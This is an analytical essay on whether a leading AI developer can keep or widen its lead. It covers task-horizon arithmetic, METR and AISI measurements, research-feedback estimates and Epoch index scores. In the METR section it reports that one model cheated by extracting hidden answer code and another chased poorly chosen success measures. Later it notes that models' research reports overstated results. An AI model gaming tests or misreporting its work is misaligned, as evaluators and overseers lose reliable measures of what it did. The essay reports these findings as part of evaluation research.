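Ideas often spread through people, who change jobs, talk to friends and publish papers. If AI systems did most of the research, far fewer people at a company might need to understand its methods. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that whole economies leak much more than AI projects do. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology from spreading abroad, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled the designs out. A single company has fewer secrets to guard and fewer people who could reveal them.

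Secrets would also help the leader more. If a discovery usually leaks after a year and research becomes ten times as fast, the leader makes ten years' worth of progress at the old pace before its rivals find out. Kokotajlo still believed this after he withdrew his original argument. In a discussion under his review, he wrote that it would "definitely be a factor" but that he didn't know whether it would outweigh the effect of shared progress.

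Automation could also make theft more damaging. An engineer who changes jobs takes only what they remember, whereas a thief who copies the files of an AI system that does research gets all of its skills. Rivals might also find the same ideas independently, especially if they had similar AI systems working on the same problems.

Followers could pool their research too. Kokotajlo expected this to be difficult because AI progress depended on a few talented people talking face to face. That would matter less if AI systems did most of the research. A coalition would still have to keep its discoveries secret from the leader, which could otherwise combine them with its own. Secrecy would become harder as more companies and countries joined.

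## Does a small edge survive long tasks?

A rival that stays close behind the leader may still be unable to finish the same jobs. A system that gets 99% of its steps right looks almost as good as one that gets 99.9% right. But in a 300-step job where any mistake means failure, the first succeeds about 5% of the time and the second 74%. Luck averages out over separate decisions because a mistake in one doesn't affect the others, but a mistake in a long task can ruin everything that follows.

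Researchers can test this on existing AI systems. Their results show when small differences in accuracy matter and when they disappear.

### From step accuracy to task horizon

Suppose that each step succeeds with the same probability p, that the steps are independent, and that any mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then p^n. The task horizon at a success rate s is the length H at which p^H = s. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

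H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | Less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When accuracy is high, the 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. The same gain in percentage points therefore lengthens the horizon much more when accuracy is already high. Going from 50% to 51% accuracy lengthens it by 3%, while going from 98% to 99% doubles it, from 34 steps to 69.

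Once a language model is highly accurate on each step, small gains in accuracy greatly lengthen the tasks it can complete, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). This follows from the same arithmetic of compounding errors that critics often cite as a reason to doubt that models can do long tasks. A model needs 98.9% accuracy per step to have a 50% chance of completing a 64-step task. Doubling the length to 128 steps takes only another 0.54 percentage points, and doubling it again takes 0.27, so on a test of single steps, progress would seem to be coming to a stop.

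A small edge matters most in tasks near the limit of what the better system can do. Suppose one system gets each step right 99.9% of the time and its rival 99.8%. They complete a 10-step task 99% and 98% of the time, and a 693-step task 50% and 25% of the time. On a 5,000-step task, the better system is about 150 times as likely to succeed, but it still fails more than 99% of the time.

### A task with the plan supplied

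Sinha and colleagues wanted to know whether models fail at long tasks because they can't work out what to do or because they make mistakes while doing it. They gave each model a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their values and added them to a running total. Since the model was given all the knowledge and planning it needed, it only had to carry out the steps.

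The first experiment compared seven models from two families: Gemma 3, with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and Qwen3, with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion. Each model received one word per turn and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family got the first step right nearly every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, had made a mistake in more than half of its trials.

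A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per step would produce a horizon of 15 turns. Since the first step was nearly perfect, later steps must have been less reliable. When Sinha and colleagues tested each skill separately, the models could easily look up a number or add two numbers. The difficulty came from doing both while keeping track of the total.

Larger models lasted for many more turns than smaller ones, and the researchers saw no sign of diminishing returns, although they tested at most four sizes from each family. This is evidence that extra capability can make a model more reliable even when a smaller model can already do each step.

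### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The models' accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. The transcript was getting longer and filling up with the model's own errors, and either could have lowered accuracy. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what proportion would be wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100.

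Accuracy was lower than at the start even when every earlier answer was correct, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further when the researchers added errors to the earlier answers. They call this further drop "self-conditioning" and suggest that it happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a transcript full of mistakes is most likely to continue with another mistake.

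Larger models still had this problem. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect on turn 100 when the earlier turns contained no errors, but they got worse as the share of errors in those turns rose.

Self-conditioning can't have shortened the horizons in the first experiment, because a trial counted as a failure after one mistake. It matters more in ordinary work, where mistakes can often be fixed. If one error makes the next more likely, a system that avoids the first also avoids the errors it would have led to, so a small edge could grow within a single task.

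The effect disappeared when the Qwen3 models reasoned before answering. Their accuracy on turn 100 was the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible explanation is that developers reward such models for completing tasks during training, which weakens their tendency to continue a text in the most likely way. Another is that the transcript left out the models' earlier reasoning, so they approached each turn afresh. Telling models to recheck their previous totals worked less well, because the checks took up space and introduced new errors.

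Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could complete in one turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could complete no more than six. The table shows the longest sums that four leading models of 2025, using reasoning, completed at least 80% of the time. The last column gives the step accuracy that would produce each result if errors were independent and equally likely at every step.

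| Model | Developer | Steps | Implied step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 120 | 99.81% |

On this calculation, GPT-5 could do a task five times as long as Claude Sonnet 4 could because it was about 0.04 percentage points more accurate per step. It made about one fifth as many mistakes per step, a large difference even though the gap in percentage points was small.

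Sums like these don't resemble most work. A short computer program could add up the numbers perfectly, so an AI that can write and run programs would do as well as a more accurate rival. Sinha and colleagues consider success on their task necessary for long real-world tasks but not sufficient. They also examined recorded failures from three more realistic tests of AI agents and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning, though judging which steps had gone wrong was partly subjective.

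A larger set of experiments gives some support to the simple formula. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) covers 10,664 runs by nine models. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the best-fitting curve was a geometric decline, which is what a constant chance of error per step would produce. In the other eight, success held up until a critical length and then dropped sharply. Near that length, a slightly better system could nearly always succeed at a task its rival nearly always fails.

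### Do AI agents have a half-life?

Real work rarely divides into equal steps, so the evaluation group METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's Thomas Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models was doubling about every seven months.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) showed that a model with a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a human fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve. Under this model, each AI agent has a half-life. If it has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a human a day, it has a 25% chance of completing one that would take two days.

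Under this model, the 50% horizon should be about 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon. Across the AI models METR tested, it was four to six times as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the study, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was 15 minutes.

The constant-failure-rate model fitted people less well. They succeeded at about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 6% of twelve-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%.

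In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant half-life. A new analysis by Gus Hamilton had convinced him that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Hamilton used a more flexible formula:

chance of success = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

Here t is the length of the task, λ sets the scale, and k describes how the failure rate changes during the task. The failure rate stays constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. The table compares three workers who all have a 50% horizon of one hour.

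| | 15-minute task | 1-hour task | 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate (k = 1) | 84% | 50% | 0.4% |
| AI models (k = 0.6) | 74% | 50% | 9% |
| People (k = 0.37) | 66% | 50% | 22% |

If the failure rate falls as a task goes on, AIs will complete long tasks more often than the half-life model predicts, but short tasks less often. Ord warns that the 99% horizon, the length of task an AI completes 99% of the time, is very uncertain, though it matters for much useful work. Hamilton's formula gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and we can't tell from the data which is right.

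Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that these curves can't even show whether failure rates fall within a task, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of error per step in half of its tasks and a 1.9% chance in the other half. Its average accuracy per step is 99%, and its failure rate doesn't change during a task. Yet its 50% horizon is about 115 steps and its 80% horizon about 25, a ratio of nearly five. Most successes on long tasks come from the easy half, so the agent appears to improve as it goes along.

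Zhao looks for better evidence in repeated runs. If the failure rate within each task is constant, an AI should be as likely to succeed twice on one task as to succeed once on an equally difficult task that is twice as long. For five leading models in METR's original data, two successes on the shorter task were more common than one on the longer task, which suggests that failure rates rise during a task. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained its human completion times. The pattern could also arise if, as tasks get longer, their difficulty for AI increases faster than the time people need to complete them.

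The dispute over k affects how much an edge is worth. Suppose the leader is half as likely as its rival to fail at any given moment. The leader's horizon is then 3.2 times as long as the rival's if k is 0.6, twice as long if k is 1, and 1.4 times as long if k is 2. The leader keeps an edge in every case, but a failure rate that rises during a task would make that edge considerably less valuable.

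### METR's newest measurements

In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14 and a half hours and an 80% horizon of only about an hour. The ratio of about 14 is much higher than a constant half-life or Hamilton's typical value of k would predict. Both horizon estimates are very uncertain. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest.

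The forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year by early 2026, up from about threefold before 2024. Its author expected growth to slow again once companies were devoting a sizeable share of their computing power to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success.

METR has since struggled to measure the horizons of the best models. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. The model still sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it pursued poorly chosen measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR (2026) also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that revealed the expected answer, so its horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and counted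 the cheating. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November, abilities useful for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

Even on METR's older figures, returns to computing power diminish much less steeply when we measure completed tasks than when we measure test loss, as sceptics do. Task horizons doubled every seven months, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. Estimates that Ord cites in his work on intelligence explosions put growth in effective computing power for training at about twelvefold a year. Each tenfold increase in effective computing power therefore went with horizons about three times as long, whereas on OpenAI's 2020 curve it would have raised accuracy by only 12%. The comparison is rough, because companies were also changing how they trained their models.

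### Correcting mistakes and sharing them

An agent that catches its own errors can have a long horizon without being very accurate. Suppose it gets 1% of steps wrong but notices and repairs 90% of those mistakes before they do any damage. Only 0.1% of steps then cause a failure, so its 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to 693, ignoring the extra steps that repairs take.

A follower could offset the leader's edge in accuracy by repairing a larger share of its mistakes. If it gets 2% of steps wrong but repairs 95% of those mistakes, it has the same horizon as the leader. Kwa and colleagues noticed that newer agents were much better at adapting to mistakes than GPT-4, which often repeated actions that didn't work.

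Checking works poorly when the checker has the same blind spots. Suppose a second copy of the AI reviews every step and misses only 1% of the errors it can recognise. If it can recognise every kind of error, the 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to 6,931. But if one fifth of the errors come from a misunderstanding that both copies share, the horizon rises to only about 333 steps. Catching more of the recognisable errors would then hardly help, because the shared errors cause almost all of the remaining failures.

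METR's data suggest that such shared causes are common. Zhao cites a finding by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian that when a model attempted the same task several times, its attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% they would have expected if the attempts had been independent. With five tries at each task, an agent that has an independent 50% chance on each attempt will succeed at least once 97% of the time, while an agent that can always do half of the tasks and never the other half will still succeed on only half.

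Sinha and colleagues similarly found that having a model answer each turn many times and taking a majority vote improved its horizon only slightly. Letting the model reason for about as many tokens helped far more. A developer can't count on thousands of copies alone to make up for a less reliable model.

### Computing power and wins in board games

Board games let researchers measure an advantage against an opponent that is trying to win. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained AI players of different sizes on Hex, in which each side tries to connect two edges of the board. Over much of the range tested, a player with twice its opponent's computing power won about two thirds of the games. If each player's share of wins is proportional to its computing power, as this result suggests, a player with 1% more computing power than its opponent wins only about 50.2%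 of games.

Oren Neumann and Claudius Gros found in similar experiments, including some with Connect Four, that the gains flattened as players approached perfect play. On long tasks, the gains can instead grow as accuracy approaches 100%. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy removes less than one mistake per thousand steps, but it makes the horizon ten times as long. More accuracy stops helping only when both systems can reliably finish every task anyone wants done.

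### The hardest simulated network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated computer networks, which requires many successful steps in sequence. Its early test, "The Last Ones", had 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average.

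If every step were equally difficult and success on each were independent of the others, a 30% success rate would imply a step accuracy of about 96.3%. The average attempt would then complete 18 steps, somewhat fewer than the actual 22. If step accuracy rose to 99.7%, more than nine in ten attempts would succeed.

A later test produced a much sharper contrast. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest network in every completed run, while their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11, because an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth.

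The network had stronger security than the one in the earlier test, and its designers hadn't deliberately left a way in. AISI gave the models no human help and switched off the safeguards that normally restrict hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The results therefore don't show how often the public versions would succeed against a defended company.

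These results do show that one developer's models can go from constant failure to constant success within a few releases, but we can't tell how small the underlying improvement was. If errors are independent and equally likely at every step, raising the success rate from 5% to 95% requires a 58-fold reduction in the per-step error rate. In a 100-step task, that means raising per-step accuracy from 97.0% to 99.95%, which is a small gain only when measured in percentage points. The newer models might also have acquired a skill the older one lacked, in which case this calculation wouldn't apply.

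### Long horizons at rival companies

The experiments support the claim that a system with slightly higher accuracy at each step can complete much longer tasks than a rival, provided that accuracy is already high, mistakes are hard to repair and both systems face the same difficulties. It is less certain how far this advantage extends to ordinary work, because even METR's best data can't show whether agents become more or less reliable as a task goes on.

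A longer horizon also gives a developer an advantage only over rivals whose models have shorter ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones, after Claude Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In a later comparison, The Decoder reports, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 both came close to completing the simulation, while the best models anyone can download were about seven months behind. For the harder network, AISI has published results only for OpenAI's models, so those results can't show whether OpenAI was ahead of other developers.

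A company seven months behind the leader can complete tasks half as long as the leader's if horizons double every seven months, and about a quarter as long if horizons grow tenfold a year. That ratio stays the same as horizons grow, provided both companies improve at the same steady pace.

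## Is the research feedback strong enough?

A company that stays seven months behind will fall further behind in capability if AI speeds up AI research strongly enough. In the example of two isolated projects, this happened only when feedback strength was above 1, meaning that a 1% improvement in AI technology raised the pace of progress by more than 1%. Several economists have tried to work out whether AI research has reached that point.

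### A chain of three factors

Cunningham and colleagues treat the loop as a chain. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. Progress can keep speeding up without extra people or chips if

return to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

The product isn't the feedback strength itself, but it passes 1 at the same point, as Burtsev's reproduction number does.

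The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithms are twice as efficient when developers need half as much computing power to train an equally capable model. Cunningham and colleagues use figures in which efficiency and effort both triple every year, so the return is 1.

The last factor comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining the results of many benchmarks. Doubling the computing power used to train a model raises its score by about 4.5 points. In the formula's units, the response is 4.5 divided by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 6.5. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling the efficiency of the algorithms raises the score by the same amount.

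If x is the amount that one point on the index adds to research effort, the condition becomes

1 × x × 6.5 > 1

So x has to be about 0.15, meaning that each point adds 15% to research effort. A doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, which at that rate roughly doubles research effort, just enough to keep progress from slowing down. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would be at this threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

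Nobody has measured x directly, but Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate by comparing two Claude models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies hadn't conclusively shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes the product of the three factors only 0.56.

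Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It is the engineers' own estimate, and in a separate METR survey, technical workers put their gains at 1.4-fold to twofold. Research also takes more than labour, and an engineer who writes code four times as fast doesn't get four times as many chips to test it on. In August 2026 Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Even if research speed doubled over 16 points, the gain would be only about 4% per point.

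### How easily the result could change

An average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues point out that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine of the 16 points, x would recently have been at the threshold.

The return to research is uncertain too. Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from 1.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training at small scale, to tenfold a year for all methods together. If the tenfold figure is right and research effort triples each year, the return is 2.1 and the threshold for x falls to about 7%, below the rough estimate of 9%. But OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than threefold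 a year, the return is lower and the threshold is higher.

The claim that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining therefore depends on which of several poor estimates we use. It also leaves out the effect of revenue. A better model earns more, which pays for more chips and data, and the model's owner gets that benefit before its rivals do.

### If AI did all the research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines a later stage, when AI can do all the research, and whether progress would then accelerate even if nobody added chips. More efficient software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, so the outcome would depend almost entirely on the return to research.

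Eth and Davidson illustrate this with AI researchers that each write one paper a month. At first there is one researcher, which takes two months to write the two papers needed to double the software's efficiency. The same chips can then run two researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If each takes 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress keeps speeding up.

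The return is below 1 in the first case and above 1 in the second. Forethought estimates a return of 1 to 4, based on past progress in several kinds of software plus an allowance for improvements missing from the data. But developers made that progress while their computing power was growing, so Eth and Davidson lower the estimate to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips.

A newer paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), separates the number of AI researchers that a given stock of chips can run from the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If only the first improves, the tasks that still need humans limit progress. If only the second improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks and the total amount of AI labour doesn't grow. For the feedback to be strong enough, the return has to be above 1 for both.

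Tadepalli estimates the return for the share of tasks from METR's task horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. The lengths of METR's test tasks suggest that each doubling would let AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. This gives a return of 3.45, well above 1, but the range is 0.60 to 8.22. The return for efficiency is only 1.07. The table compares it with some earlier estimates that Tadepalli collected.

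| Kind of software | Return to research | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models, earlier estimate | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Language models, Tadepalli's estimate | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. The ranges reflect how much researchers disagree, and the model leaves out some possible obstacles, such as a shortage of chips for experiments, so the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The result is compatible with the estimate of 9% per point, because Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop can sustain itself with today's partial automation, whereas Tadepalli asks what would happen if automation kept advancing at its recent rate.

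A return just above 1 would widen a lead only slightly. In Tadepalli's model, once AI does nearly all the research, a hundredfold increase in cumulative research speeds up growth by only about 38% if the return is 1.07. If capability at first doubles every year and the follower stays three months behind, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's would rise from 1.19 to about 1.27. With a return of 2.5, at the top of the range, the same increase in research would speed up growth about a thousandfold, and the leader would pull far ahead.

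### Do experiments hold research back?

Millions of AI researchers would be of little use if they had to wait for chips to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how far thinking can replace experiments from how four AI companies responded to prices between 2014 and 2024.

Computing power became much cheaper over that period compared with researchers' pay. When pay rose by 1% relative to the price of computing, the companies used about 2.6% more computing power per employee. This strong response suggests that computing power and researchers can easily replace each other. If so, a large number of AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

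Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw computing power. Because the best models kept growing, an experiment close to their size became more expensive even as chips got cheaper. By this measure, the response was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If it is zero, adding researchers without experiments, or experiments without researchers, would achieve nothing, like adding bus drivers without buses.

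The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training its models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development computing power for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. The exact fraction wouldn't matter if it had stayed the same, but nobody knows whether it did.

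Forethought suggests ways around the bottleneck. More efficient algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and researchers can use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. If these methods aren't enough, a leader with cleverer AI but no more chips than its rivals would soon stop extending its lead.

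### Algorithms that reward the biggest computers

The number of chips a developer owns may also determine how much it gains from a new algorithm. An earlier study estimated that algorithms for training language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of that gain by training small models with and without the main improvements of the period. They could account for a gain of less than tenfold.

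They then trained models of several sizes using two designs: the transformer, which underlies today's language models, and the LSTM, an older kind of network. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. If the trend continued up to the training budgets of 2023, the advantage would be about 350-fold. A better rule for balancing a model's size against its training data also helped large developers more than small ones. These two changes made up 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

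A developer with a 2023 frontier computing budget gained a total of about 3,360-fold from a decade of ideas. One with roughly a millionth of that computing power may have gained only 20-fold, even though both could read the same papers. These figures rely on a long extrapolation from experiments whose largest model had only 29 million parameters.

The finding undermines a key assumption of *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, which three of the same researchers wrote. That paper assumes that a developer with $1,000 gets the full benefit of every new algorithm. The effect is smaller between close rivals. If the gain rises smoothly between the two budgets, a company with twice its rival's computing power gains about 29% more from the same decade of ideas.

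Big developers may also find such ideas first, because a developer that can run only small experiments could discard the most valuable ones. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, a way of saving memory. Its benefits weren't obvious when researchers tested it on small models in 2019, but it became important as models grew. The paper also reports a combined gain of about 3.5-fold from three improvements that work at any size, compared with 10- to 50-fold for the transformer at large scale.

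Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithms have kept improving even though few experiments are now nearly as large as the best models. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company can use hundreds of advanced chips, far more than most outsiders have. Still, a follower doesn't need to match the leader's computing power. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million, on more powerful chips, for its largest Llama 3.1 model.

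Scale also affects the three-factor calculation. The response of 6.5 applies when developers add computing power. If new algorithms give their full benefit only on larger computers, they will raise capability by less when the number of chips is fixed, so x would have to be higher than 15%. Cunningham and colleagues add that developers may have found algorithms that suit larger computers because they expected to have them. An AI that had to improve itself on fixed hardware might look for different algorithms.

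### What AI did for AI research in 2026

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The company divided the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and used its own models' ratings of how far AI had automated it. Tadepalli points out that Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the list or the ratings.

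If Claude instantly did the 26% of the work that it leads and didn't help with the rest, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The speedup would grow more steeply as that share rose, reaching twofold at 50% and tenfold at 90%.

Claude's judgement has also improved. Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with the researcher's. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude did at least as well as the researcher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time by April 2026. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, at OpenAI from a fairly vague prompt.

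Tests of whole research projects have gone much worse. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which models tried to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The models hadn't seen the human method, which has a model teach itself from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, although their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The models' reports also overstated the results.

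That test involved only one human method, but newer evidence supports the same conclusion. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded AI systems on Epoch's own work, such as planning research projects, and the best two scored 65% on average. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reports that in November, five models fell short of the target on 25 machine-learning research problems, each with a 12-hour limit.

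Spending more on agents doesn't yet solve the problem. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. People who had worked on the same task estimated that human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply but had almost stopped finding new ones after a few thousand dollars of spending.

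### Narrow acceleration

AI did best in these tests when a computer could check the answer quickly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider a narrow acceleration, in which AI would get rapidly better at work such as optimising code while its broad capabilities improved at the old pace. The feedback loop depends only on the skills that improve algorithms, so skill at running a business or planning a ten-year research programme could lag far behind.

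A narrow acceleration may also end quickly. The parts of training that AI can't improve would soon account for most of the cost, and some improvements have a low limit. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can run at most twice as fast on that chip.

The leading company would gain a large advantage in some kinds of work, while its lead in others would change little. It might pull far ahead in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, while its rival's AI remained almost as good at negotiation or medical research. A rising score on coding benchmarks would then exaggerate the company's overall lead.

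Even so, a narrow lead could matter a lot. If the leader could run its AI at a tenth of the cost, it could make ten times as many decisions for the same money, and a small edge in each decision would add up sooner. Narrow progress could also become broad. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI searching for better benchmark scores might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

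### Which measurements would settle it

CSET's *When AI Builds AI* concludes that existing evidence isn't good enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that nearly all of that evidence depends on what companies choose to release. The most useful missing number is probably how fast the best models become cheaper to run at a given level of performance. Tadepalli calculates that knowing it would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Companies would have to measure the efficiency of their algorithms at several scales to see whether small developers benefit equally.

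To estimate x, a company could randomly assign a new model to some of its research teams and compare their results with those of teams using the old one. The trial would have to measure research progress, because merging eight times as much code doesn't necessarily lead to eight times as many discoveries. The company could use Epoch AI's proposed standard list of AI research tasks to check how much of the work the trial covered.

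Settling the dispute about experiments requires a different trial, in which a company varies both the amount of labour and the number of chips each team gets. As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, and both. If either alone would add little but both would add a lot, chips will limit what AI researchers can achieve.

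Companies would also have to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the last of these. To tell whether the leader's advantage was growing, we would need the same figures from its rivals and some measure of how much they were learning from the leader.

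## How large are leads, and how long do they last?

Companies don't publish most of those figures, but outsiders can test released models to see which is best and how soon rivals match it. The longest consistent record is the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose scores go back to early 2023.

### How the index works

A single benchmark can't track a lead for long, because the best models usually approach full marks within one to three years. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that the index links 41 benchmarks. When the same models take two tests, their scores reveal which test is harder, so Epoch AI can then compare models that never took the same test. The formula comes from a method for comparing students who sat different exams, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains:

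expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

As with Elo ratings, the zero point is arbitrary, so only the difference between two scores is meaningful. A model with 174 points is 5 points ahead of one with 169, but it isn't 3% more capable.

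### A five-point lead

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored 174, putting Anthropic five points ahead of OpenAI. The previous high was 169, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. At that rate, a five-point lead is about four months of progress. Models without this kind of reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, which would make the same lead ten months.

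Given the finding that doubling the computing power for training adds about 4.5 points, a five-point lead is equivalent to training with about 2.2 times as much computing power.

How often a given lead wins depends on the task. The value of α is 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. In a contest that follows the Elo formula, a five-point lead would win 60% of the time with the α for WeirdML and 74% with the α for ARC-AGI.

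By 17 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Anthropic's Fable 5.2. OpenAI can't have done four months of work in eight days, so its model must have been nearly ready when Anthropic released Fable 5.2. The gap between two release dates can reflect the companies' schedules more than their progress.

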